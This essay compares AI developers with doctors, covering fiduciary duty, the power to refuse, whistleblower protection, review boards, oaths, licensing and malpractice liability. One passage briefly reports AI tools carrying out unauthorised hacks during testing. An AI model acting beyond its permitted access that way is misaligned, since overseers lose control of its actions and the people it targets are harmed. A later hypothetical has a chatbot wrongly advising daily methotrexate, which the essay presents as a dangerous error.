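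Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the best-known case against the comparison in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. Reviews had found that many of these principles resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well in AI, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and strong accountability.

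### Whose interests come first?

Doctors disagree about what health is and how to promote it, but they share the aim of making the patient better. Professional codes and the law turn that aim into a fiduciary duty. Mittelstadt argues that AI development has no equivalent of the patient. If an insurer buys a model to predict which medical claims it can refuse, the developer's customer is the insurer, and a patient whose claim is refused may never learn that the model exists. The insurer's interests conflict with the patient's, so deciding what is ethical becomes a contest between them.

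Like AI developers, doctors work for organisations with interests of their own. According to the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of American doctors in private practice fell from 60 per cent in 2012 to 42 per cent in 2024. A hospital manager can press a doctor to see more patients or discharge them sooner. Mittelstadt anticipated this point but argued that developers face greater pressures, and that strict regulation stops hospitals from sacrificing patients to profit. He overstates how well regulation protects patients, since regulators took years to stop Farid Fata from giving chemotherapy to people without cancer.

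Doctors owe a duty to their patients even when they work for an employer. An employed doctor who harms a patient on a manager's orders can still lose a lawsuit or a licence. So working for a large company does not rule out an AI developer owing a duty to someone outside it.

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies holding sensitive personal data should be "information fiduciaries", which, like doctors and lawyers, may not use what they know against the people who confided in them. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company that makes its money from advertising could not be loyal both to its users and to shareholders who profit from exploiting them. A fiduciary duty would suit a chatbot that advises one person about their symptoms better than a model that ranks patients for a scarce transplant, because the model has no obvious beneficiary.

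OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This weakens Mittelstadt's claim that companies owe their main duties to shareholders. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so an injured patient cannot sue on that basis.

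Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies. That duty normally requires reasonable precautions, but it would not by itself require a company to put users first, as a fiduciary duty would.

A European human rights convention requires health care to meet professional standards. In a 2021 report for the Council of Europe, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Mittelstadt found it unclear whether those standards would bind AI developers. This uncertainty matters less while a doctor who owes the patient a duty checks the AI's work. Mittelstadt thought that systems treating patients with minimal human involvement were still far off. Less than four years later, Utah agreed to a prescribing trial in which doctors gradually stop checking most of the AI's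 decisions.

### A shared history

Medicine has had centuries to work out what makes a good doctor, and its scandals led to new rules, such as the Nuremberg Code on research, written after the Second World War in response to the experiments of Nazi doctors. Mittelstadt points out that AI developers come from many disciplines and have had no comparable turning point. The ACM's code is short and theoretical compared with the AMA's, which gives detailed opinions on particular medical practices.

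Without detailed norms, developers can agree on a word and mean different things by it. For example, a "fair" model for detecting heart attacks might miss the same share of cases, and raise the same share of false alarms, in women as in men, or its warnings might be equally reliable for both sexes. If heart attacks are more common in one sex, an imperfect model can't meet both definitions, so someone has to choose between them.

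Like AI development, medicine lacked shared norms before it became a profession. Regulars, the orthodox physicians of the time, and homeopaths disagreed about even the basics of treatment. Norms can also form quickly once people want them. For example, anaesthetists went from Harvard's rules to a national standard in about a year.

This reply shows that a short history need not permanently prevent an occupation from acquiring common norms, but the way medicine acquired them is less encouraging. Medicine did so partly by excluding rivals, over many decades, and after scientific discoveries had strengthened one side. The anaesthetists moved faster because they all did similar work and could see the same injuries in insurers' files. People who build dosing software could probably agree on detailed norms in the same way, but it is hard to imagine one set that would also suit people who build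 hiring tools and video generators.

AI development may be at a turning point now. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes a summer in which AI tools carried out unauthorised hacks during testing. It is too early to know whether these incidents will have the same effect as Henry Beecher's exposé of medical research, because eight years passed between that exposé and the law that created a national commission.

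### From principle to practice

A principle such as "avoid harm" is too general for an engineer to build from, so someone has to derive a more specific norm, for instance that a dosing tool must account for kidney function. Someone must then turn the norm into a requirement, such as a test on several hundred patients with kidney disease and a maximum number of overdoses. Mittelstadt stresses that each step needs its own justification. People who all accept the principle may still disagree about how many overdoses to allow.

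In medicine, ethics committees, professional boards and hospitals turn the four principles into practical guidance, and doctors rarely consult the principles directly. In AI, Mittelstadt found that researchers had tried methods for building values into technology mostly in universities. Companies had reason to drop these methods when they cost money or delayed a product.

Defenders of principle-based ethics reply that nobody meant principles to work alone. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made the four principles famous, expect people to specify them for each situation and weigh them when they conflict. Mittelstadt accepts this account of medicine, so the criticism applies to organisations that publish principles without working out how to apply them. In 2022, Elizabeth Seger agreed that high-level principles are a poor starting point for design rules but argued that they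 can still influence the culture in which developers work.

Seger's argument is plausible, but the evidence suggests that publishing principles isn't enough to change a culture. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that found no discernible effect from merely having a code of ethics. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. That fits the two experiments in which the ACM code made no detectable difference.

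AI developers have better methods now than in 2019. Medical device standards predate 2019, but more health products now contain AI. Companies that build general models have also written safety frameworks and test their models against them. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved a model in autumn 2026 after it failed the company's own safety tests. So a written standard can stop a release, though in this case the company both set the tests and decided how to respond to the result.

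Nobody has shown how many injuries either these methods or medical ethics training prevents, so medicine's lead here is smaller than Mittelstadt suggests.

### Accountability

Mittelstadt argues that outside penalties make a profession's own rules work. Doctors take their code seriously partly because a board or a court might enforce it, but computing societies have no penalty that strong.

Medical accountability is arguably weaker than it looks on paper, since boards often act late and pressure from malpractice suits has no clear link to better care. Still, a board can at least remove a dangerous doctor eventually.

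AI companies are more accountable than they were in 2019, when Mittelstadt wrote. Since then, the EU has adopted its AI Act and new product liability rules, and people have filed lawsuits over chatbots in the United States. These changes mainly affect companies, which partly follows Mittelstadt's advice to worry less about unethical individuals and more about unethical organisations and business models. The same paper also recommends licensing people who develop high-risk systems. The two ideas are compatible, since hospitals and doctors each need approval, but only the focus on organisations has made much progress.

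### One patient or millions

A doctor usually treats one patient at a time, while a model may advise millions of people in a day. If a chatbot answers ten million health questions a day and gives dangerous advice in one answer out of every 100,000, it endangers 100 people a day. A family doctor who saw 20 patients a day and erred at the same rate would make one such mistake about every 20 years.

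Each patient runs the same risk in both cases, but scale changes what counts as reasonable care. A million-dollar safety test would be absurd for one family doctor, but for a chatbot with ten million users it costs ten cents per user. Unlike doctors, developers can also test a model on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it and then correct a mistake for everyone at once.

Scale also makes it harder to apply a doctor's duty to put the patient first, because that duty can't settle a conflict between two users. A doctor can usually concentrate on the patient in the room, but a developer has to choose one policy for everybody. Making a chatbot refuse questions about large doses of a painkiller may protect a suicidal teenager but fail a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets.

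In medicine, people who write treatment guidelines or design drugs face this kind of choice, so they are a closer match for AI developers than a family doctor is. A chemist doesn't need a medical licence to design a drug, because regulators protect patients mainly by testing the drug.

Developers also rarely meet the people they harm. Mittelstadt cites research suggesting that people are more likely to act unethically the further they are from potential victims. Unlike a surgeon, who sees the patient the next morning, an engineer may never learn that a badly chosen threshold killed someone.

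### Shared responsibility

Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible. In the dosing example, one team may have chosen hospital records that include few patients with kidney disease. Another trained the model, a third designed the tests, and a manager approved the release. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew. Mittelstadt adds that large AI systems are opaque, so often nobody understands the whole system or can trace a failure to one decision.

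Hospitals have this problem too, as the *Salgo* case showed. Medicine manages it partly by assigning responsibility in advance. When a company tests a new drug on patients in the United States, a named investigator at each site must sign a commitment to conduct or supervise the study personally. The investigator may delegate tasks but remains responsible for them.

An AI company could name someone in the same way for each release. The main danger is that it would choose a junior employee to take the blame. Naming someone is fair only if they have the information to judge the system and the authority to delay its release. Few engineers have that authority, so the person would usually have to be a senior manager. Personal responsibility is therefore possible, but for far fewer people than the medical model covers.

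### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write much of the code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted. The share has grown since. In a survey that Anthropic published in December 2025, 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that they used its model, Claude, in about 60 per cent of their work. More than half thought they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude. These estimates are self-reported and already a year old, and the field changes every few months.

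An engineer can be responsible for approving code they didn't write, just as a senior doctor is responsible for supervising a resident properly without performing every procedure. But a senior doctor can watch a resident work and ask for reasons. An engineer who approves 10,000 lines of AI-written code in an afternoon has not really supervised anything. If the company set a schedule that left no time for review, it deserves more of the blame.

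Some of the people Anthropic surveyed worried that they were losing the skills needed to check Claude's work. This could make review less reliable just as companies come to depend on it more.

Code is also only part of an AI system, because a model learns much of its behaviour from data. Even if people had written every line of the training program, none of those lines would contain an instruction to double the dose. Engineers therefore have fewer things to answer for, but these are important: what they asked the AI to build, which data they used, how they tested the result and what they told the people who approved it. For example, an engineer who never tested the dosing tool on patients with kidney disease can't blame the AI that wrote the code.

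### The power to refuse

Doctors have more power than AI developers to refuse work they think is wrong, though less than many people assume.

US law protects doctors' refusals most clearly in a few areas. A hospital that receives certain federal funds may not dismiss a doctor for refusing, on moral or religious grounds, to perform an abortion or a sterilisation. Elsewhere, a doctor usually needs to point to a specific rule to be protected. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, opposed testing a diarrhoea medicine intended partly for infants because it contained a lot of saccharin, which scientists at the time suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

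The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that employers may not fire people for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a professional code of ethics can sometimes express such a policy. Pierce was a doctor, but she still lost her case. The court saw a difference of medical opinion rather than a breach of any clear rule, and noted that the company could not test the medicine on people without government clearance. Her position was much like that of a developer who thinks a product needs more testing.

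California, where several leading AI companies are based, protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. An engineer who refused to falsify safety records for a medical device would have a strong case. An engineer who refused to release a chatbot because they thought it needed another month of testing probably wouldn't, because few laws specify how much testing a chatbot needs.

A doctor's refusal carries more weight because doctors are licensed. If a doctor won't perform an operation, the hospital must find another licensed doctor, who owes the patient the same duties. If someone at an AI company refuses a task, the company can give it to anyone it likes, or to an AI system.

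Two resignations in 2026 show how this works in practice. Jacob Coxon left the industry in September after three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. AFP quotes him as saying that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that exceeds human intelligence and can improve itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon, without calling the companies' safety work fake, argued that it could not withstand the competition, because researchers saw the dangers but believed that a rival would move faster if they stopped.

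Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He considered the risk from current models low, but said that Anthropic was trying its best and had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems. He and Coxon therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether a conscientious person should stay.

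David Robinson left OpenAI the following month after three and a half years there. He was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blames the company's culture (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Constantin quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company was not careful enough as it rushed from launch to launch. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

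If Robinson is right, more ethics training for OpenAI's engineers would not solve the problem. He recommends learning from nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. But nuclear safety also relies on individuals, since American regulators license reactor operators as well as plants.

In an open letter, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urges staff who put safety first to follow Coxon and Robinson in leaving the leading companies (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledges that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argues that their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race. He has an interest in persuading them, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI developer that wants to recruit such people.

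Medicine has no real equivalent of the advice to improve a dangerous institution by leaving it. Careful doctors who left a dangerous hospital would abandon their patients, and they could complain to a regulator instead. If the most cautious AI researchers resign, the work may pass to people who worry less. But Bengio quotes Coxon on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down, and people who think that way may not achieve much by staying.

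A single resignation also puts little pressure on a company that can hire a replacement. Joint action may work better. Mittelstadt finds some hope in protests by Google employees, which came before the company's 2018 decision not to renew a Pentagon contract.

### Who may speak out?

An employee who can't stop a project may still be able to warn someone outside the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue that the law offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal.

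Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. California law makes this kind of dispute easier for a doctor. If a hospital knows that a member of its medical staff has filed a formal complaint about patient safety and punishes that person within 120 days of the filing, the court presumes retaliation unless the hospital rebuts it.

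Speaking out can also conflict with a company's legitimate need for secrecy. OpenAI parted with three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. A company spokesperson said the three had mishandled sensitive information, as quoted in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about Robinson's resignation. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the public needed to know what type of information was involved. Doctors face a similar conflict over patients' records, but the law specifies when a doctor may disclose them and to whom.

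Since January 2026, California has had a safety law for the most advanced AI models that includes its own whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who trained models, might not have.

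It also covers only very large dangers, such as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An engineer who discovers that a dosing tool is harming patients one at a time would have to rely on other laws. Federal protection is still only proposed, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to broaden the proposal.

### Is research ethics a closer model?

These comparisons all start from a doctor treating a patient. Some of the mismatches disappear if we start from medical research instead. A doctor usually offers a treatment whose effects are fairly well known, while a medical researcher, like the developer of a new model, tries something whose effects are partly unknown, often with a large team and a sponsor who wants results.

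American research rules require an institutional review board to approve a study before it begins. A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It checks that the researchers have reduced the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. The board can demand changes, reject the plan or suspend a study that goes wrong.

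A review board suits AI development because it reviews projects, so it doesn't need to work out which of 300 engineers made a particular decision. It also acts before anyone gets hurt, so a worried employee may not have to choose between staying silent and resigning. For a new health chatbot, a board could ask who tested it, which patients the tests left out, and what would make the company withdraw it.

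But the rules have large gaps, because they mainly cover federally funded research and studies of FDA-regulated products. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this affected the emotions in their own posts. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study and analyse the results, but Cornell decided that its board did not need to review it because Facebook had collected the data itself. A company that tests a new chatbot on the public can usually avoid review for a similar reason.

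Some AI risks also fall on people whom review boards are not set up to protect. Federal rules tell the boards to consider harm to participants and to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board could therefore approve a study in which volunteers safely use a biology model, even if criminals might later use the same model to make a weapon.

Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who wanted money from one of its AI programmes had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel discussed the plan with them before the university released the funds. In a survey after the first year, 58 per cent of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design, but they may have wanted to please the university, and the survey did not measure harm.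 Stanford could insist on the review because it controlled the money. An AI company pays for its own research, so a review board there could stop a project only if the company or the law gave it that power.

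## What would a medical-style requirement for AI developers involve?

Proposals to treat AI developers more like doctors range from a spoken oath to malpractice suits against individual engineers. An oath would be cheap and quick to introduce, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous product. A compulsory licence could provide that power, though it would probably also raise costs and keep some capable people out of the field. A more modest proposal would require a named, qualified person to approve each high-risk system before release. Some health regulators already require something similar.

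### An oath

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, had the idea of an oath for AI engineers while watching her son take a doctor's oath at medical school. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) sets out nine promises, called the "Hinton Oath" after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Some are very broad, such as using one's skills to improve human life, but others are specific enough for an engineer to break, such as disclosing the sources of training data and refusing to create tools that people can't oversee, control or reverse.

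The idea dates back to at least 1995, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat suggested a Hippocratic oath for scientists as he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize. In 2018 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, adapted a modern medical oath for people who work on AI. The next year, the mathematician Hannah Fry called for an oath for mathematicians and computer engineers. *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to* (Thompson, 2026) makes a similar case for the technology industry.

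An engineer who takes an oath may not be able to keep its promises. At a company that keeps its training data secret, an engineer who disclosed the sources would probably lose their job and might face a lawsuit. Doctors' oaths don't solve this problem either. Medical schools use different versions, and state boards punish doctors for breaking laws and professional standards, not for breaking the oath.

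Suskind presents the oath as a first draft, meant to guide engineers and give them a sense of shared purpose. It may help people who already want to act well, but the two experiments on the ACM's code give little reason to expect much from an oath alone.

An oath can carry penalties that make it close to a licence. Since 2015, Dutch bank employees have had to take an oath, and a disciplinary body can fine those who break the accompanying rules up to €25,000 or ban them from banking for up to three years.

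Even a voluntary oath could have legal effects. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that people who sue a company may cite its aspirational public statements as evidence of the care it should have taken. If a company advertised that all its engineers had sworn never to release an uncontrollable tool, an injured customer's lawyer would quote the oath in court.

### Compulsory training

Sharma wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics. Her best evidence is about technical skill. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers rushed to release hundreds of tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course. A review she cites examined 62 models that used chest scans and found none fit for clinical use. Many developers had made basic mistakes in training or testing their models. Some had used scans of children as examples of patients without COVID, so their models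 learned to tell children from adults.

Training that people can skip may not reach those who need it. Sharma cites a government report which found that only 5 per cent of the 200 FBI agents with access to facial recognition had completed the training for it.

A degree requirement would miss developers who are already working and those without a computing degree. They would need something like doctors' continuing medical education. Other occupations do this on a small scale. The National Association of Realtors, for example, requires its member estate agents to take two hours of fair housing training every three years.

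But ignorance is only part of the problem. The Volkswagen engineers who objected to the cheating software already knew it was wrong. Training could have taught them where to report it, but a regulator would still have had to act.

### A named person who approves the system

When an American engineering firm designs a public building, a licensed engineer normally puts a personal seal on the final drawings and becomes legally responsible for them. Sharma would apply this to AI by making the person who gives a product final approval responsible for everything in it, from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

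Her main example is the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two suspended walkways in the lobby collapsed in July 1981, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. A later change hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections.

In Sharma's account, the lead engineer approved the change verbally and assumed that whoever was managing that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own work. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this defence and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

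Sharma sees the same risk in AI development, where the work is also split between teams. Making one person responsible for the whole gives them a reason to check that the parts are safe together.

The penalties in the Hyatt case also show why the engineers' licences mattered. The society, a voluntary body, suspended the lead engineer's membership. Missouri's licensing board went further and revoked two engineers' licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

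An AI model is much harder to check than a walkway. An engineer could have calculated the load on the connection, but nobody can calculate every answer a chatbot will give. The person who approves a model would therefore have to vouch only that the company ran suitable tests, set limits on the model's use and has a plan for when it fails. This is still a demanding standard. The Hyatt engineers lost their licences for failing to make a check they could have made.

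Some makers of health products must already appoint someone to be responsible for compliance or safety. Under EU law, a medical device manufacturer must have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance" with suitable qualifications and experience. This person must ensure that the company checks its devices properly before release, and the company may not penalise them for doing so. In England, suppliers of health software to the NHS must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who approves the safety documents.

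### Sharma's licence

Sharma's 2025 plan would give legal force to both training and final approval. Because AI products cross state borders, Congress would create a federal board, and nobody could build commercial AI products without its licence. Universities would offer accredited degrees, and the board would assess each applicant's competence. The board would also have to decide whether to require a particular degree, an examination or several years' experience. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) leaves these questions open.

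The board would also define who counts as an AI engineer. Sharma thinks anyone who trains a model should need a licence, but would let the board decide whether people who only collect data or run tests need one too. The board could create several levels of licence and change the boundaries as the work changed.

Licensed engineers would have to follow technical and ethical standards far more detailed than the ACM's code. Sharma's model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, proposing criteria and testing them in practice, and the public could comment. Standards for AI would need frequent revision, which Sharma expects engineers to do faster than legislators could.

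Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the rules. After an investigation and a hearing, a tribunal could order more training, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence. To stop engineers from protecting one another, Sharma would put members of the public on the board and give at least half the seats to people who don't practise AI engineering. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could handle enforcement.

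A medical-style requirement would appeal to engineers because it would strengthen their position when they disagree with an employer. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that they could dissent "without having to resign". As with doctors, anyone hired to replace them would also need a licence. This would help most when an order breaks a specific rule. It would have helped Jacob Coxon less, because he objected to the whole race to build more powerful AI.

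The plan exempts research laboratories and open-source communities, where people share code or models freely. Sharma compares them to doctors who do laboratory research without treating patients. But she also complains that the founder of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built its product from open-source code and published research, and that people can strip the safeguards from open models. Clearview would have needed licensed engineers to sell its product, but a group that gave away an unsafe medical model might need none, even if thousands of patients used it.

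In an interview published by Fordham University, Sharma responds to critics who say that AI is too young for professional standards and that a licence would stifle innovation. She says that AI already has some standards, and that a profession can accept several schools of thought while banning clearly bad practice. She is also willing to see fewer products on the market if researchers remain free to make discoveries. Keeping useless diagnostic tools off the market is reasonable, but some patients would also have to wait longer for good ones.

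### Earlier attempts to license software engineers

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM's council opposed licensing the following year, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. In 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society on software engineering as a profession, because it thought the project had become too closely tied to licensing.

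Critics of licensing within the ACM feared that it would give the public false confidence, since experts still disagreed about how to build dependable software. The usual route to an American engineering licence also posed a practical problem, because it began with an examination on subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers need.

Supporters kept trying, and in 2013 the national council that writes engineering exams for state boards introduced a software exam. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council withdrew it after April 2019.

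We can infer little from this failure about whether a compulsory licence would work, because hardly any software job required the optional one. Engineers had to study for a difficult examination and got almost nothing in return. The failure does show that companies and customers did not value the licence enough to create demand for it, so supporters of an AI licence can't expect it to spread voluntarily.

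Licensing is less common in engineering than Sharma suggests in describing it as standard in "every other form of engineering, from civil to electrical". Most American engineers work without a licence, largely because many states exempt people who design products for a manufacturer. The engineers who design a car's brakes usually don't need one, and regulators rely on the manufacturer's liability and on safety rules for the car. AI developers at large companies resemble these engineers more than they resemble a self-employed architect or doctor.

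### What licences do to quality, prices and entry

Licensing reliably makes it harder to enter an occupation. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated in 2019 that it reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent on average. In 2023, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas used a different method and found that licensing raises wages by about 15 per cent and lowers employment by about 29 per cent. They calculated that workers and consumers together usually lose more than they gain.

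The evidence that licensing improves quality is much weaker. A 2015 White House report reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. It estimated that stricter licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 per cent. In a later study of an online market for home repairs, Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that stricter rules reduced competition and raised prices but did not make customers more satisfied.

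These findings may not carry over to medical AI. A homeowner can see whether a tap still leaks, but a patient can't easily tell whether a chatbot's advice is safe. American midwives between 1900 and 1940 are a better comparison. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that compulsory licences for them reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent. Licensing can therefore save lives where training is poor and mistakes are deadly. But midwives did similar work, so an examiner could test the skills they all needed, whereas an AI licence would have to cover people who do very different jobs.

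Sharma accepts that professions often use licences to keep competitors out, noting that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she notes that even critics of licensing support it for some services that customers can't judge. She relies on a balanced board and competition law to prevent abuse.

Competition law may help less than Sharma expects. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop people who weren't dentists from whitening teeth. The court held that a state board controlled by members of the profession is subject to competition law unless the state actively supervises it. But Sharma wants a federal board, and federal agencies are generally immune from those laws, so Congress would have to write other safeguards into the statute.

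### Personal malpractice liability

Under Sharma's plan, an injured person could also sue an AI engineer for malpractice. The court would judge the engineer by the profession's customary standard of care, and the engineer could not use a contract to escape the claim. Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for doctors, and to stop giving orders that might lead to claims.

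Customary care could excuse mistakes that most developers make, such as those in the COVID tools. Sharma answers that the profession's written standards would set a minimum, but that would work only if the standards addressed the mistake before someone got hurt. American courts have also been moving away from judging doctors by customary care, so she would be giving AI engineers a protection that doctors are losing.

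The threat of damages might deter engineers as weakly as it seems to deter doctors, since an insurer would usually pay. The threat to their licence would probably matter more to them.

Choi would treat an occupation as a profession in malpractice law only if uncertain science forces practitioners to rely on judgement, bad outcomes are unavoidable even when they do the work well, and society can't do without the work. A jury that sees only the bad outcome might unfairly blame a competent doctor, and if this happened often, fewer people would provide the care patients need.

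AI work partly meets the first test. Before training a model, developers choose its structure, its learning method and settings such as the number of layers, and decide how to label and clean the data. They make many of these choices by trial and error. But training is largely automatic, and developers often reuse existing software and data, so they may exercise less judgement than people who write conventional software. AI clearly meets the second test, because a model only approximates the real world and will sometimes be wrong.

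Choi thought in 2024 that AI did not yet meet the third test and compared it with early aviation. A 1938 summary of American law classed flying as "ultrahazardous", partly because it wasn't yet a common or essential way to travel. Aircraft operators therefore faced strict liability, which faded as flying became safer and more common.

Choi thinks AI companies should face strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply a professional standard where experts have to rely on judgement, and ordinary reasonable care where they agree on what to do. A Jotwell reviewer also prefers strict liability in the near term. However, Choi's claim that society could easily do without AI has quickly become less plausible. Some patients in Utah can already use AI to renew their prescriptions, and if patients come to rely on it, the case for moving to the later standards will get stronger.

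Another reason Choi gives for caution about professional self-government is that many leading AI researchers have said the industry can't control the dangers by itself. It would be odd to give special deference to an occupation whose own leaders doubt that it deserves any.

Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether AI engineers must be licensed before courts apply a customary-care standard to them. Sharma thinks courts won't apply that standard without a licence, and the Missouri software case supports that prediction. Choi replies that a licence shouldn't be a condition, because courts developed malpractice law when medical education was still chaotic. Sharma is probably right about what most judges would do today, but Choi explains the doctrine's origins better.

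Strict liability makes it easier to compensate victims because a court doesn't have to find out who was careless, but skipping that inquiry is a loss if the aim is to change how engineers work. Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* for moving attention from AI systems to the people who build them, which negligence suits do better than strict liability. A legislature could get both benefits by making the company pay victims automatically and having a separate board investigate individuals.

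### Bills and proposals in 2026

The main American proposals of 2026 focus on AI companies, their systems or the professionals who use them. Unlike Sharma's proposal, they don't require developers to hold a licence.

The most drastic proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval before deploying an advanced system, which is more like approving a drug than licensing a doctor. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, a far harsher penalty than losing a licence. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress when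 its sponsors announced it in September.

California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The Illinois law also requires an audit, and a Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), objects that the profession the law describes doesn't exist. If other states copy the requirement, the first people in AI to need a professional qualification may be auditors rather than developers, because there are far fewer auditors to train and their work is easier to define.

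Other bills concern work that already requires a licence. New Hampshire's senate passed one in March on the use of AI to provide licensed services (NH Cornerstone, *SB640*, 2026). In May, a New Jersey committee approved another that would create a model policy for licensed professionals who use generative AI (Woolston, *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*, 2026). A pharmacist using a chatbot might have to follow such a policy, but the engineer who built the chatbot would not.

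AI companies' leaders have signed an agreement with the White House to police themselves. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* explicitly rejects industry self-regulation and calls for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems, with real authority to prohibit them. Sharma's board might satisfy these campaigners if its public members had real power, but probably not if engineers controlled it.

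Sharma told Gosier that professionalization was "not a quick fix, like passing a law", and that engineers first need places outside their companies to meet and share what they know.

### An example: a chatbot that advises on medicines

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines, using a general AI model that it rents from a much larger company and adapts. A patient with rheumatoid arthritis has just picked up methotrexate, which people with this condition take once a week. She asks the app how to take it, and it tells her to take it every day. Pharmacists know this mistake well, because daily doses can damage the bone marrow and kill.

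A doctor might never see this advice, so the app wouldn't qualify for the exemption that Tobey traces to a 2016 law, which covers software whose reasoning doctors can review. That makes the app a good candidate for a strict scheme. The scheme below combines Sharma's licence with the approval rules for health products.

Of the 40 employees, the licence might cover the six who choose and adapt the model, select its medical data, design the tests and approve the release. The web designer and sales staff wouldn't need one. The company's pharmacist already has a pharmacy licence. Engineers at the larger company would need AI licences too, because their company sells the underlying model. They couldn't reasonably be held responsible for every app built on it, but their standards could require them to tell customers how the model performs on medical questions and to give notice before changing it.

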